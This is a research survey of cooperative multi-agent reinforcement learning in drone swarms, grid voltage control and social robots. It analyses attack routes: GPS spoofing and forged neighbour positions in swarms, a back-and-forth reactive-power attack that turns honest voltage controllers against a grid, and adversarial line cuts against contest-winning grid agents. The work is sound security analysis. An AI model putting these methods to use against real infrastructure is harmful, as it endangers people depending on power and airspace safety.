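The winner of the 2024 NATO-funded Sapience contest used two drones and reinforcement learning for a cooperative task, but the coordination was mostly central or scripted (Hickling, Hogan and colleagues, 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Autonomous Decision-Making for Cooperative Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles*).

Two quadrotors, each about a metre across, had to map a mock disaster site and deliver aid to mannequins inside an indoor structure of 10.8 by 6 metres with narrow corridors and a raised floor. Each drone steered with a policy trained alone in a simulator. The reward encouraged the policy to match a hand-written rule that attracts a drone to its goal and repels it from obstacles. In simulated validation, the chosen policy reached 304 of 320 goals with two collisions.

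The real drones carried more momentum than the policy had been trained for, and sometimes passed too close to obstacles. The team added a safety guard that pushed a drone away from anything within 0.6 m. They also limited the drones' vertical speed, because the policy's commands made them bob up and down.

A separate network divided the tasks between the drones. It ran on a laptop and sent assignments over Wi-Fi, so task allocation was centralized. On the contest layout, it produced the same routes as three conventional methods, including sending each drone to the nearest task, with a total length of 24.60 metres. On a simpler demonstration layout, its routes were 19% shorter than those of two conventional methods.

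The final deliveries had to happen simultaneously, and a script coordinated them. The drone that arrived first hovered and sent a ready signal, and once both drones had reported, the ground station ordered them to land. To improve the timing, the team also delayed one drone by ten seconds at each take-off.

Two drones mapped the site in 134 seconds, compared with 287 for one. Cooperation saved time, but the result is not evidence that the drones learned to cooperate. It shows that a sensible division of labour can win a contest without cooperative MARL.

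### A learned swarm outdoors

*Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest group of drones in these studies and the only outdoor flights. Up to 16 quadrotors flew on one learned policy. The 29-gram drones flew indoors, and larger ones flew both indoors and outdoors. The outdoor flights included moving from an underground car park to open ground and flying through dense woodland.

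Each drone trained on a local reward:

$$R_i = -u_i - \frac{w_{i1} + w_{i2} + \dots + w_{ik}}{k}$$

The term $u_i$ is a penalty for the drone's own errors, such as straying from its target or approaching an obstacle. The term $w_{ij}$ is a penalty for poor spacing or mismatched speed between drone $i$ and its neighbour $j$, where $j$ runs from 1 to $k$, the number of neighbours. This penalty counts in both drones' rewards, so neither gains by crowding the other. The drones learned to fly as a team, but like the speed-limit signs on Interstate 24, they are only loosely cooperative because they have no single shared reward, and there was also no central critic.

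Zhou and colleagues trained separate policies for passing through gaps, racing, holding a formation and tracking, then trained a small network to blend them. For patrol and exploration, a conventional planner supplied the goals or divided up the area, and the learned policy controlled the movement.

In simulation, the swarm succeeded in 96% to 100% of runs with 10 to 100 drones. Zhou and colleagues report the physical flights as individual demonstrations, so those rates don't apply to them. In one indoor race at up to 2 metres per second, the gap between drones came close to the 5 cm that counted as a collision. The researchers acknowledge that the system depends on communication between drones and has no formal safety guarantee if sensing, communication or positioning seriously degrades.

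| Flights | Physical drones | Positioning | Where the policy ran | Trained as a team? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 3, also 4 | Indoor motion capture | On board | Yes, with a shared reward | Load within about 4 cm of target |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 pursuers, 1 evader | Onboard sensors after manual set-up | Not stated | Pursuers trained against evaders | Pursuit continued in three trials |
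| Geles and colleagues | Up to 4 | 42-camera motion capture | One desktop computer | Together, but as competitors | 90.87% average completion with four |
| Hickling and colleagues | 2 | Onboard laser scanner | Steering on board, task allocation on a laptop | No | Won the contest |
| Zhou and colleagues | Up to 16 | Local estimates, no GPS in woodland | A separate decision for each drone | Yes, with local rewards | Success rates from simulation only |

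Only the outdoor flights by Zhou and colleagues go beyond laboratory hardware. The Sapience contest was a demanding test, but the researchers controlled the arena and had its floor plan.

### Military swarms

Armed forces also fly swarms. Examples from 2026 include an eight-drone British test bed, trials under AUKUS (the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and a US Army trial in Germany. A successful flight doesn't show how the drones coordinate.

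A drone swarm described as "AI-enabled" can use learned target recognition while conventional software decides which aircraft goes where. The British government described the first AUKUS swarm trial, held in England in April 2023, as a success for AI-enabled aircraft that detected and tracked military targets. It also reported that the partners had retrained models in flight. Neither statement establishes that the aircraft had learned to coordinate.

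We can count a military swarm as cooperative MARL only if we know that a learned policy makes its flight or task decisions and that its members trained together. Drone counts and footage can't establish either. Military swarms are still relevant to security because they need position data and radio links whatever software they run.

### How a fault spreads through a team

Outdoors, most drones get their position from satellites. Jamming blocks the signal and spoofing replaces it with a false one, and both happen outside laboratories. The effect on a swarm depends on whether its members are all wrong in the same way. Suppose two drones fly in line, a distance $d$ apart, and the position errors of the rear and front drones are $e_1$ and $e_2$. If they calculate their spacing from reported positions, they get

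$$d_{\text{calculated}} = d + e_2 - e_1$$

If a false signal shifts both drones' measured positions forward by 5 m, the errors cancel and the drones keep their spacing. The whole formation is in the wrong place, perhaps over a crowd, but the drones don't collide. If only the front drone's measured position shifts forward by 5 m, a true gap of 3 m appears to be 8 m. A rear drone that tried to restore the 3 m gap by moving 5 m closer would hit the front drone.

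A sensor that measures the gap directly can prevent this. The 0.6 m guard on the Sapience drones used a laser scanner, so a false position would not have disabled it, though it would still have needed enough time and space to stop the drone.

False reports from neighbours spread differently. The policy of Zhou and colleagues takes account of up to six nearby drones and gives each a weight. At normal spacing the weights are roughly equal, so one false report out of six should have limited influence. But they found that the weight tends to rise when a neighbour appears to be on a collision course or turns towards the drone. An attacker might therefore gain influence by forging a position that makes a crash look imminent. This is an inference from how the policy weights its neighbours, and the analysis rests on a simplified model that explains only about 62% of the variation in those weights.

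If a drone accepts a tampered message reporting a neighbour that isn't there, it swerves to avoid it. The real drones nearby then have to make room, and they may pass the disturbance on even if their own data is perfect. Checking each message for tampering would therefore block the false message, but it would not stop the disturbance from spreading once a drone has acted on one.

The cable-carrying team has no such reports to falsify, but all three drones depend on the motion-capture system for the load's position. If that system failed, they would all lose this essential input at once, so even a team that can tolerate losing one drone would be vulnerable. If only one drone received a false load position, it would pull against the others, much like the misbehaving drone in the experiment.

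Radio links create similar dependencies. The Sapience drones steered themselves, but each had to get its next task from the laptop over Wi-Fi. If one drone lost its connection, it would presumably finish its current task and then have nothing to do. If the laptop failed, both drones would stop working on the mission.

### What failure would cost, by mission

The most direct consequence of a coordination failure is a mid-air collision, which can destroy both aircraft. For small drones in a netted hall, that means a repair bill and a lost experiment. The potential loss is greater when drones carry a load together. The cable team and its basket weigh 3.2 kg in total, and a fall from 20 m would release about 630 joules, ignoring air resistance. One of the racing drones has about 53 joules of kinetic energy at top speed.

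On 21 December 2024, drones collided and fell during a holiday light show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates aviation accidents, traced the problem to errors in setting up the show. The show's position was misaligned, and some drones lacked the correct launch parameters.

Drone shows are scripted, so this accident was a coordination failure without MARL. It shows the harm that follows when many aircraft fly near a crowd and their plans don't match, but not how often learned teams would fail.

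When coordination fails in a search, some ground goes uncovered. In an exploration test by Zhou and colleagues, eight drones in two groups covered 97.7% of the area. After each group lost one drone, the survivors covered 98.2%, a slight increase that probably reflects ordinary variation between runs. After the loss of a whole group, coverage fell to 91.1%, which roughly quadrupled the unexplored share from 2.3% to 8.9%.

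A false report is worse than a missing drone because it can hide a gap in the search that the operator would otherwise know about. If eight drones each search an equal share of an area and one falsely reports its share as clear, the map looks complete, but a missing person who is equally likely to be anywhere in the area has a one-in-eight chance of being in the unsearched share. No drone will go back to look there unless the system filters out the false report.

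When drones that act as radio relays coordinate poorly, people can lose their connection. In simulations by Fan and colleagues, five drones with limited sensing and radio range covered 76% of ten moving ground stations on average. Without messages between drones, they covered 65%, which leaves about one more of the ten stations unconnected at any moment. The drones also duplicated more of each other's work, with the share of covered stations within range of more than one drone rising from 12% to 19%. In comparisons of this kind, the team without messages has usually been trained that way from the start. A team that had learned to rely on messages and lost them in flight might do worse.

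In armed use, a coordination failure could kill the wrong people. One drone may misidentify a vehicle and share the result, and the others may then attack it. Agreement among the drones can look like independent confirmation even when they all rely on the same report or run the same recognition network. As an illustration, two systems might each mistake a certain kind of civilian vehicle for a target 1% of the time. Both would make that mistake together in only 1 of 10,000 cases if their errors were independent, but in 1 of 100 if they always made the same mistakes. A second drone may therefore add much less protection than an operator expects.

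### The odds of a collision

The same problem affects estimates of collision risk. In a swarm of $n$ drones there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If each pair has an independent chance $p$ of colliding during a flight, the chance of at least one collision is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^{n(n-1)/2}$$

If we assume $p$ is 1 in 100,000, eight drones, which form 28 pairs, have about a 0.03% chance of a collision per flight. A hundred drones form 4,950 pairs and have about a 4.8% chance. The larger swarm has 12.5 times as many drones but about 170 times the risk. Over 100 flights, the small swarm would have about a 2.8% chance of at least one collision, while the large one would almost certainly have one.

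This calculation treats all pairs alike, although drones at opposite ends of a formation are very unlikely to meet. If each of the hundred drones came close to only six others, there would be 300 relevant pairs and the risk would be about 0.3% per flight. The risk therefore depends on the swarm's layout as well as its size, and an operator can keep it much lower by holding drones in fixed, well-separated positions than by letting them all mix freely.

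Both estimates assume that collisions between different pairs of drones are independent. Shared software can make that assumption false, even without an attacker. When Geles and colleagues raced four copies of a policy trained alone, they all took the same racing line, and the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85%. In Orlando, errors in preparing one show affected many drones at once.

An attacker breaks it deliberately. A false signal can reach many drones at the same moment, and an attacker can wait until they are close together. Let $q$ be the chance of an attack on a given flight, and suppose that an attack always causes a collision. The total risk is then

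$$P_{\text{total}} = q + (1-q)P$$

If $q$ is 1 in 1,000, the risk for eight drones rises from 0.028% to 0.128%. Making ordinary collisions ten times rarer would reduce it only to 0.103%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the attack. A long record of safe flights would not reveal the risk of an attack if nobody attacked the swarm during them.

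## Do learned teams dispatch electricity, and what would a failure of coordination cost?

No electricity grid appears to run on cooperative MARL. Researchers have trained many teams of agents to control voltage in simulated networks. Engineers have tried related software on working equipment, but the field trials described below used either a method that does not learn or one that was not identified. A reinforcement-learning controller did reach the control centre of a Chinese grid company in 2019, but it was a single agent.

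Power grids are still a natural use for a learned team, because the agents affect each other through the wires even if they exchange no messages. When one solar plant changes its output, the voltage changes at every other plant on the line.

### Voltage on a line full of solar panels

Dispatch means deciding how much each power station, battery or flexible load should produce or consume, so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost. Voltage control keeps the voltage at every point on the grid within limits. Both now involve many distributed energy resources (DERs), which are small generators, batteries and controllable loads connected to the grid.

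Alternating current carries two kinds of power. Active power does work, such as heating a room or turning a motor. Reactive power measures energy that flows back and forth between the network and the equipment and does no work on average. It is still useful for controlling voltage, because injecting reactive power raises the voltage nearby and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

Engineers usually state voltage "per unit", as a fraction of its intended value. On a 230-volt supply, 1.05 per unit is 241.5 volts. For a single line, a good approximation in these units is

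$$V_{\text{far}} \approx V_{\text{sub}} + RP + XQ$$

where $V_{\text{far}}$ and $V_{\text{sub}}$ are the voltages at the far end and at the substation, and $P$ and $Q$ are the active and reactive power that the far end sends towards the substation. $R$ is the line's resistance and $X$ is its reactance, the opposition it offers to a changing current. Suppose $R$ and $X$ are both 0.1 and the substation is at 1.00. If solar panels at the far end export 0.7 units of active power, the voltage there rises to 1.07. If they also absorb 0.3 units of reactive power, it falls to 1.04.

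An inverter, the device that converts a panel's direct current to alternating current, can absorb reactive power. If its total capacity is $s$ and it is carrying active power $p$, it has $\sqrt{s^2-p^2}$ left for reactive power. An inverter with a capacity of 1.0 has 0.6 left when the panels produce 0.8, and nothing left when they produce 1.0. Each inverter can therefore absorb the least reactive power at sunny midday, when the voltage problem is worst, so a line may need several inverters to absorb it at once.

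The established alternatives all have drawbacks. Adjustable transformers and capacitor banks are usually at the substation, too far away to correct the voltage well at the end of a long line. "Droop" control sets each inverter's reactive power from its local voltage, using a fixed curve. This needs no communication but doesn't adjust for what the other inverters are doing. A central optimiser needs an accurate model of the network and may respond too slowly when clouds pass over. Inverters controlled by a learned team might respond as fast as under droop control while also adjusting for each other.

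### One inverter pushing the wrong way

Suppose the voltage at the far end of a line is 1.07 per unit and the limit is 1.05. Three identical inverters sit one third of the way along the line, two thirds of the way along, and at the far end. At full capacity, they can shift the far-end voltage by 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015 per unit respectively. An inverter further out has more effect because its reactive power travels through more of the line.

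| What the inverters do | Far-end voltage | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None of them acts | 1.070 | No |
| All three lower the voltage | 1.040 | Yes |
| The first pushes the wrong way | 1.050 | Only just |
| The second pushes the wrong way | 1.060 | No |
| The third switches off | 1.055 | No |
| The third pushes the wrong way | 1.070 | No |
| All three push the wrong way | 1.100 | No |

An inverter that pushes the voltage the wrong way does twice the damage of one that switches off, because the team loses its contribution and must also offset an equal one in the opposite direction. The third inverter cancels the other two completely. They run at full capacity and the extra current wastes energy in the wires, but the far-end voltage is the same as if no inverter had acted.

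A false reading can cause this even if the third inverter is working properly and has not been hijacked. If the reading shows a local voltage of 0.94, injecting reactive power is the right response to it. In the example of two drones choosing between two sites, a second false reading happened to undo the damage done by the first. On a power line the errors add up, and an attacker who deceives all three inverters pushes the voltage to 1.10.

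### Voltage control as a team problem

In 2021, Wang, Xu and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, turned this task into a public benchmark. They cast it as a Dec-POMDP with these parts:

- **Agents:** each solar inverter is one agent. The three test networks have 6, 22 and 38 of them.
- **State:** the demand at every connection point (a "bus"), the active and reactive output of every solar plant, and every voltage.
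- **Observations:** each agent receives the measurements from its own region of the network, with some random sensor error. A region holds one to four solar plants.
- **Actions:** each agent chooses a number between $-c$ and $c$, the share of its spare capacity to use for reactive power. A positive number injects and a negative one absorbs. The constant $c$ limits how hard an inverter may push.
- **Transitions:** the equations of power flow determine the new voltages, and demand then changes at random.
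- **Reward:** all agents receive the same score,

$$r = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \ell(v_i) - \alpha\,\bar{q}$$

Here $N$ is the number of buses, $\ell(v_i)$ is a penalty for the voltage at bus $i$, $\bar{q}$ is the average reactive power the inverters use, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty on that use. The target voltage is 1.00 per unit, and the safe range is 0.95 to 1.05.

The shape of the penalty mattered. A penalty proportional to the deviation applies even to harmless differences inside the safe range, so the agents waste reactive power trying to reach exactly 1.00. A squared penalty is gentler near the target, but agents trained with it may correct the voltage too slowly once it leaves the safe range. The benchmark's designers proposed a bowl-shaped curve that is nearly flat around 1.00 and steep outside the limits.

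Two features of this design, both separate from the learning algorithm, affect security. First, the reward averages over all buses, so a bad voltage at one house in a network of 141 buses barely changes the score, and a team could earn a high reward while regularly delivering bad voltage to the same customer. Second, the network owner collects the measurements and sends the same set to every agent in a region, so an attacker who tampers with them could mislead up to four inverters together. The benchmark involves no attacker, so this second point is an inference from the design.

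Wang and colleagues regard MARL's lack of transparency and guarantees as an obstacle to using it in power networks. They chose local voltage control partly because they think it tolerates errors better and has milder consequences when it fails. That makes it a sensible place to begin, but success there would not show that learned teams are ready for parts of the grid where an error could spread.

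### The Jiangsu prototype

The reinforcement-learning system that came closest to running a real grid was a prototype at State Grid's Jiangsu Electric Power Company. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020) report in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* that they deployed it in the company's control centre in November 2019. It exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes and could calculate a decision in under 20 milliseconds.

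The prototype covered the high-voltage network of one city, Zhangjiagang, which has 45 substations, about 100 lines, and 12 generators in five power plants. One neural network received the voltages and power flows from the whole area and produced a voltage setting for each plant, which applied to all its generators. The system was therefore a single agent with five outputs, and Diao and colleagues list a multi-agent version as future work.

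Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the researchers collected 7,249 snapshots of the grid. They report valid settings for 99.41% of the snapshots, all but about 43, and an average reduction of 3.6% in energy lost in the lines. Voltages were outside the permitted range of 0.97 to 1.07 in 1,019 snapshots. The agent fully corrected 1,014 of these and improved the other five.

These are good results, but a power-flow program calculated them from recorded states of the grid, so they do not show how Zhangjiagang's voltage responds when generators follow the agent's commands. The paper describes a pilot in which those commands would switch real equipment in a small zone as still "underway". The published evidence therefore counts as simulation on the four-level scale, even though the software ran in a real control room.

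The agent may also have been tested on data it had seen in training. The researchers copied the data twice, shuffled it and set aside 20% for testing. If copies of the same snapshot could end up in both the training and test sets, most test cases had already appeared in training. This test can't establish whether the agent would do as well on new days.

The Jiangsu agent kept learning, whereas the policies on most machines are frozen. Three training processes ran in parallel, and the team updated them twice a week with new grid data. These updates help a controller keep up with a changing network, but they also mean that false measurements can change the policy itself.

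### Teams on simulated networks

The multi-agent results are more recent and come from test feeders, which are standard computer models of local networks. In *KAN-Enhanced Graph Learning for Active Voltage Control in Dynamic Power Systems*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained teams on two of the networks from the 2021 benchmark. Their method gives the central critic a map of the network, and each inverter then acts on measurements from its own bus. The main measure is the share of time steps in which every voltage stays between 0.95 and 1.05.

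| Method | 6 inverters, 33 buses | 22 inverters, 141 buses |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 98.7% | 83.6% |
| MADDPG, an older team method | 85.8% | 82.6% |
| MAPPO | 71.1% | 65.2% |

Each step lasts three minutes. At these rates, the new method would leave at least one voltage out of range for about 19 minutes a day on the small network and nearly four hours a day on the larger one. MAPPO, the algorithm behind the speed-limit signs on Interstate 24, would do so for about seven hours on the small network and eight on the larger one. The measure counts a voltage of 1.051 the same as one of 1.15, so it doesn't measure how dangerous those hours would be.

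The new method's lead over MADDPG also shrinks as the network grows, from about 13 percentage points to one. When the researchers added and removed lines during operation, the method scored 98.8% and 84.2%, slightly better than on the unchanged networks. They compared it only with other learning methods, so a grid company can't tell from the results whether it would do better than the droop curves or central optimiser the company could use today.

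*Multi-Agent Deep RL for Three-Phase Voltage Control and Balancing in Distribution Systems*, by Kandukuri, Liu and colleagues, reports a much smaller test, in which three agents controlled reactive power on a 13-bus feeder with one decision an hour. After training on 30 days of data from the Baltimore-Washington region, the agents cut voltage violations from an average of 13.2 per day to zero on ten further days.

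The comparison method, though, was meant to balance the three phases, not to control voltage. The phases are the three alternating currents that together carry power through most networks, and the method balanced them perfectly. Under the learned team, the average imbalance at one bus rose from 0% to 2.37%, and it occasionally exceeded the 3% threshold that the researchers cite. Imbalance can overheat motors, so the agents had solved the voltage problem that their reward emphasised but created a milder one.

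Kandukuri and colleagues describe the agents as fully distributed during operation, but each receives the other two agents' previous actions and the average imbalance of the whole network. An attacker could falsify these messages. The researchers acknowledge that the very steady voltages, between 0.999 and 1.002, reflect a simulation without measurement noise.

Other recent work gives little reason to expect that grid companies will adopt learned teams soon. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark designed with European grid operators, found that existing reinforcement-learning methods struggle with the physical constraints and long time horizons of real networks. In *PowerZooJax* (September 2026), another benchmark, some learned controllers brought voltage violations close to zero in most simulated episodes but still broke the limits at times. A version of PPO that explicitly penalizes violations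 had more of these failures than ordinary PPO.

Some researchers use a single learning controller instead of a team. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning for the Coordination of Distributed Energy Resources*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a central controller for a simulated microgrid, a small network that can manage its own generators, batteries and heating or cooling loads. They consider the difficulty and instability of training from scratch a major barrier to real use, so their controller first imitates past operating decisions, then learns by trial and error.

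### Trials on working equipment

Two American projects did reach the field. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes software that coordinates inverters, batteries and other devices. Engineers first connected the software to real inverters in a laboratory while a computer simulated the rest of the grid. This exposed the software to late messages and slow data links. They then tested it in Lubbock, Texas, at a wind-research facility and a university microgrid that includes a data centre.

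The published field evidence is thin. The team ran one full day with the controller and one without it, and reports that the voltage, normally about 5% too high, moved closer to its target. Differences in cloud cover or demand between the two days could explain the change. Sandia National Laboratories calls the controls "AI-driven" without saying whether they use reinforcement learning or separate learned agents, and the description of one platform that coordinates many devices suggests central control.

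The other project used a real team of controllers, but they did not learn. Washington State University's *Field demonstration of networked microgrid distributed control technologies* reports on a test at the Electric Power Board of Chattanooga, Tennessee, in which a group of microgrid controllers jointly controlled the voltage on the utility's working network. They used a consensus algorithm, in which each controller repeatedly adjusts its own value towards its neighbours' values until all of them agree. Engineers write this rule by hand and can often prove in advance that the controllers will reach agreement.

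| System | Does it learn? | Is it a team? | Level of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Simulation |
| Kandukuri and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Simulation |
| Diao and colleagues, Jiangsu | Yes | No | Simulation on real grid data, in a control centre |
| Sandia National Laboratories, Lubbock | Not stated | Not stated, probably central | Field trial |
| Washington State University, Chattanooga | No | Yes | Field trial |

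A small trial of a learned team in an office building or a fleet of batteries could easily have attracted little notice. But the Chattanooga test shows that a utility that wants decentralised control doesn't have to wait for MARL, because it already has a simpler way to get it.

### How honest controllers can amplify an attack

A group of controllers can become unstable even without an attacker, and even if each controller would be stable alone. Suppose one controller corrects 80% of any voltage error at each step. An error of 0.010 shrinks to 0.002, then to 0.0004. If three such controllers act on the same line without coordinating, together they correct 240% of the error. The error becomes −0.014, then +0.020, then −0.027, and keeps growing until the inverters reach their limits.

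An attacker can exploit the same dependence deliberately. Suppose a hijacked plant can shift the voltage by 0.03 in either direction. Alone, it could move the voltage only between 0.97 and 1.03, which is within the limits. But if it raises the voltage and waits, the other controllers absorb reactive power until the voltage returns to 1.00. When the plant suddenly reverses, its push and the controllers' correction both lower the voltage, which drops to 0.94, twice as far from 1.00 as the plant could move it alone. Once the controllers have adjusted again, the plant can reverse again and make the voltage jump to 1.06.

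Two other researchers had worked out this attack earlier, and Veith, Wenninghoff and colleagues tested it in a simulated medium-voltage network in *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs* (2022). The attacker controlled three buses, and honest controllers ran six. The attacking plants alternated between injecting and absorbing as much reactive power as they could. With sunny July weather and changing demand, the voltage rose above 1.25 per unit. After two or three swings, the simulator could no longer solve the power-flow equations, which may indicate a collapse but doesn't describe one.

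The researchers then replaced the scripted attack with a reinforcement-learning agent. The agent had measurements only from its own buses and no information about the network's layout or the controllers' rule. Its reward favoured extreme voltages and had no term for oscillation. It still learned the back-and-forth attack, and switched direction much faster than the script had.

Each controller under attack followed a fixed formula that changed its reactive power in proportion to the voltage error; none belonged to a cooperative MARL team. A learned team might be vulnerable too, because an attacker can provoke a response from any controller that corrects voltage. But it might also respond less predictably and be harder to exploit. Veith and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

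Their simulation also favoured the attacker. The researchers made the solar plants unusually large, at 50 MVA each (roughly the capacity of a wind farm), so that the effect would appear quickly. They left out the rules that limit how fast a plant may change the voltage, and they acknowledge that a real operator would disconnect the attacker after the first oscillation. The attack is best understood as evidence of a weakness in the control rule, not as proof that three hijacked solar farms could bring down a network.

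### Attacks on prize-winning grid agents

Other researchers have attacked controllers that do learn. Learning to Run a Power Network is a series of contests in which software keeps a simulated grid working by rerouting power and adjusting generators. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a second agent to defeat the winners of two 2020 contests by disconnecting power lines. The attacker could attack only once every 50 steps and could target only about a sixth of the lines. The researchers also barred it from disconnecting any line whose loss would cause an immediate blackout.

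Each step represents five minutes, and a full run of 864 steps lasts three days. On the larger grids, the two winners survived for these average times:

| Attack | KAIST agent | PARL agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 738 steps (about 61 hours) | 864 steps (three days) |
| Random line cuts | 55 steps (about 4.6 hours) | 104 steps (about 8.7 hours) |
| Cuts chosen by the trained attacker | 35 steps (about 2.9 hours) | 7 steps (35 minutes) |

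The attacks in the last row were white-box. For a black-box version, the researchers trained the attacker on one agent and used it against another. An attacker trained on the third-placed agent from one contest cut the KAIST agent's survival from 790 steps to 118. The attacker trained on the KAIST agent ended the third-placed agent's run after 98 steps, while an attacker trained on the third-placed agent itself took 186.

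That last result suggests the attacker had learned which lines the grid needs, and only partly how each agent chooses its actions. If so, keeping the software secret would offer little protection. The same result also makes it harder to attribute the damage to a weakness of machine learning. Random cuts alone were enough to ruin both winners' performance, and nobody tested a human operator or a conventional program against the same attacks, so we don't know how much better they would have done.

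These victims were also single controllers rather than cooperative teams. Each could see the whole grid, which should make its job easier than that of a team with partial views. The attacker had to be able to open circuit breakers, and anyone who can do that can damage a grid whatever software runs it. Pan and colleagues found that training the KAIST agent against the attacker helped it survive longer but didn't prevent blackouts under attack.

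### From a tripped inverter to a national blackout

On a local line, failed voltage control would usually cost little. High voltage shortens the life of appliances, and inverters disconnect to avoid damage. If three 100-kilowatt solar plants went offline for four hours, they would lose 1.2 megawatt-hours, worth $120 at $100 per megawatt-hour. These disconnections also tend to limit the failure. Resistance matters at least as much as reactance on low-voltage lines, so losing a solar plant's active power lowers the voltage.

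In high-voltage transmission lines, by contrast, reactance is much larger than resistance, so reactive power largely determines the voltage. If a plant that was absorbing reactive power disconnects because the voltage is too high, the voltage can rise further and disconnect the next plant.

This happened in Spain on 28 April 2025. Shortly after half past twelve, a chain of overvoltages and disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. Restoring the transmission network took about 12 hours in Portugal and more than 15 in Spain. In the official European inquiry, an expert panel under ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, identified failures to control voltage and reactive power as central to the collapse. Many Spanish renewable plants were operating at a fixed ratio of reactive to active power, so unlike the inverters in the worked example, they didn't adjust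 to the rising voltage.

Cooperative MARL did not cause the blackout, and the Spanish government's investigation found no sign of a cyberattack. The blackout is relevant because it shows how much can be lost when voltage control fails at that level. It also complicates the case against learned controllers, because generators that respond to voltage are part of the remedy. Either a well-tested team of learned controllers or a simple droop curve might have helped.

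An attack on a learned team could do comparable damage only if the team controlled a large amount of generation on the transmission network, or so many local plants that their combined error would affect that network. None of the learned teams described here controls real generation. Manufacturers could create that risk by installing one shared policy in the inverters of thousands of plants. The December 2025 attack on Polish wind and solar sites shows that intruders can already reach many such plants at once, without a learned policy to exploit.

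## Do robots that work among people use it, and who is hurt when coordination fails?

Small teams of robots have used policies learned with cooperative MARL to move among people, but only in short tests. The two team tests described here totalled 62 runs, each with two robots and one to five people walking around them. Neither test took place in a working hospital, care home or delivery service, although researchers often give such places as the reason for the work.

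A social robot moves among people or interacts with them, such as a hospital delivery cart or a museum guide. Some researchers use multi-agent learning to train several of these robots as a team. Others use it to train a single robot, with the other learning agents standing in for pedestrians only in the simulator. That robot may become very good at avoiding people, but it has no learned teammates once it leaves the simulator, so its record is weak evidence about coordination within a team.

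### Learning to pass people in a corridor

*Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017) used simulated agents as pedestrians at MIT. The work is now dated, but it clearly shows how a robot can learn social norms.

Each simulated agent observes its neighbours' positions, velocities and sizes. It doesn't know where they are going or how fast they would like to walk. All the agents use the same policy, so each learns to expect that the others will give way much as it does itself. The reward has two parts:

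$$R = R_{\text{col}} + R_{\text{norm}}$$

$R_{\text{col}}$ rewards an agent for reaching its goal and penalises it for hitting a neighbour or coming within 0.2 m of one. $R_{\text{norm}}$ penalises it for being on the wrong side. For example, if the robot's goal is more than 3 m away and someone is walking towards the robot, 1 to 4 m ahead and up to 2 m to its right, the robot loses points until it moves over, because people who keep right pass with the other person on their left. Similar penalties cover crossing and overtaking. It is fairly easy to specify when a robot is breaking a rule, even though nobody can write down exactly how people walk.

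Chen and colleagues then put the policy on one wheeled robot and sent it to ten random goals in a campus building at a walking pace of 1.2 metres per second. The people it met were tourists and students between lectures, not recruited participants. About ten people a minute came within two metres of the robot. The goals were more than 50 metres apart on average, so it probably had at least 70 such encounters. A safety driver walked five metres behind and never had to intervene.

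*A review of mobile robot motion planning methods* (2021) classifies the underlying algorithm as MARL with centralised training and decentralised execution. This describes the training fairly, but the robot was on its own in the building.

### Robots trained as a team

*Multi-Robot Cooperative Socially-Aware Navigation Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) trains a team of robots with MAPPO. The system, SAMARL, gives a robot 10 points for reaching its goal and takes away 20 for any collision. Within 0.45 m of a person, the robot loses $1/d$ points per step, capped at 5, where $d$ is the distance in metres. The system also gives a reward when all the robots are at their goals. The robots exchange no messages, and each relies on its own camera.

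In simulations with three robots and ten pedestrians, the whole team arrived safely in 93% of runs. The physical test used two robots and five volunteers in an open space 16 m square, and succeeded in 12 of 14 runs (85.7%). The paper does not explain the two failures, so in each case a robot could have run out of time or hit somebody.

In a more informative test from October 2026, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026, *CoopUQ*) trained robots to share what their laser scanners detect, so that one robot can warn another about a person behind a corner. Each robot combines its own data with its neighbours' and predicts which parts of the floor around it will be occupied over the next second. It also maps how uncertain that prediction is.

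The reward is 10 points for arriving and −20 for hitting a person, plus smaller terms for progress and time. On those two numbers alone, a robot that would otherwise stay blocked gains from a dash for the goal whenever the chance of hitting someone is below one in three:

$$10(1-p) - 20p > 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

No hospital would accept that bargain. The researchers therefore added a separate safety cost, which a robot incurs when it is too close to an area that is probably occupied or hard to predict. Training maximises the expected reward $J^R$ while keeping the expected cost $J^C$ below a limit $\epsilon$:

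$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\eta \ge 0}\; J^R(\pi) - \eta\,\big(J^C(\pi) - \epsilon\big)$$

The multiplier $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty for exceeding the limit. It rises while the team exceeds the limit and falls once the team is within it. But the limit applies to an average over many runs, so unlike a safety guard, it does not forbid any particular dangerous move.

In simulation, cooperation raised the success rate from 75% to 90% and cut the share of robot runs that ended in a collision with a person from 10% to 3%. With unfamiliar layouts, denser crowds or faster walkers, the collision rate rose back to an average of 10%.

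The physical test used two small wheeled robots in two lobbies and two corridors, with one to three people who had not been told to avoid the robots. In the comparison method, SCOPE, each robot predicts on its own.

| Physical test | Robots | People | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | Passers-by, about 10 a minute within 2 m | 10 | No intervention by the safety driver |
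| Wang, Mao and colleagues | 2 | 5 | 14 | 12 successes, 2 unexplained failures |
| Wang, Yao and colleagues, CoopUQ | 2 | 1 to 3 | 48 | 45 successes, 1 collision, 2 timeouts |
| Wang, Yao and colleagues, SCOPE | 2 | 1 to 3 | 48 | 28 successes, 15 collisions, 5 timeouts |

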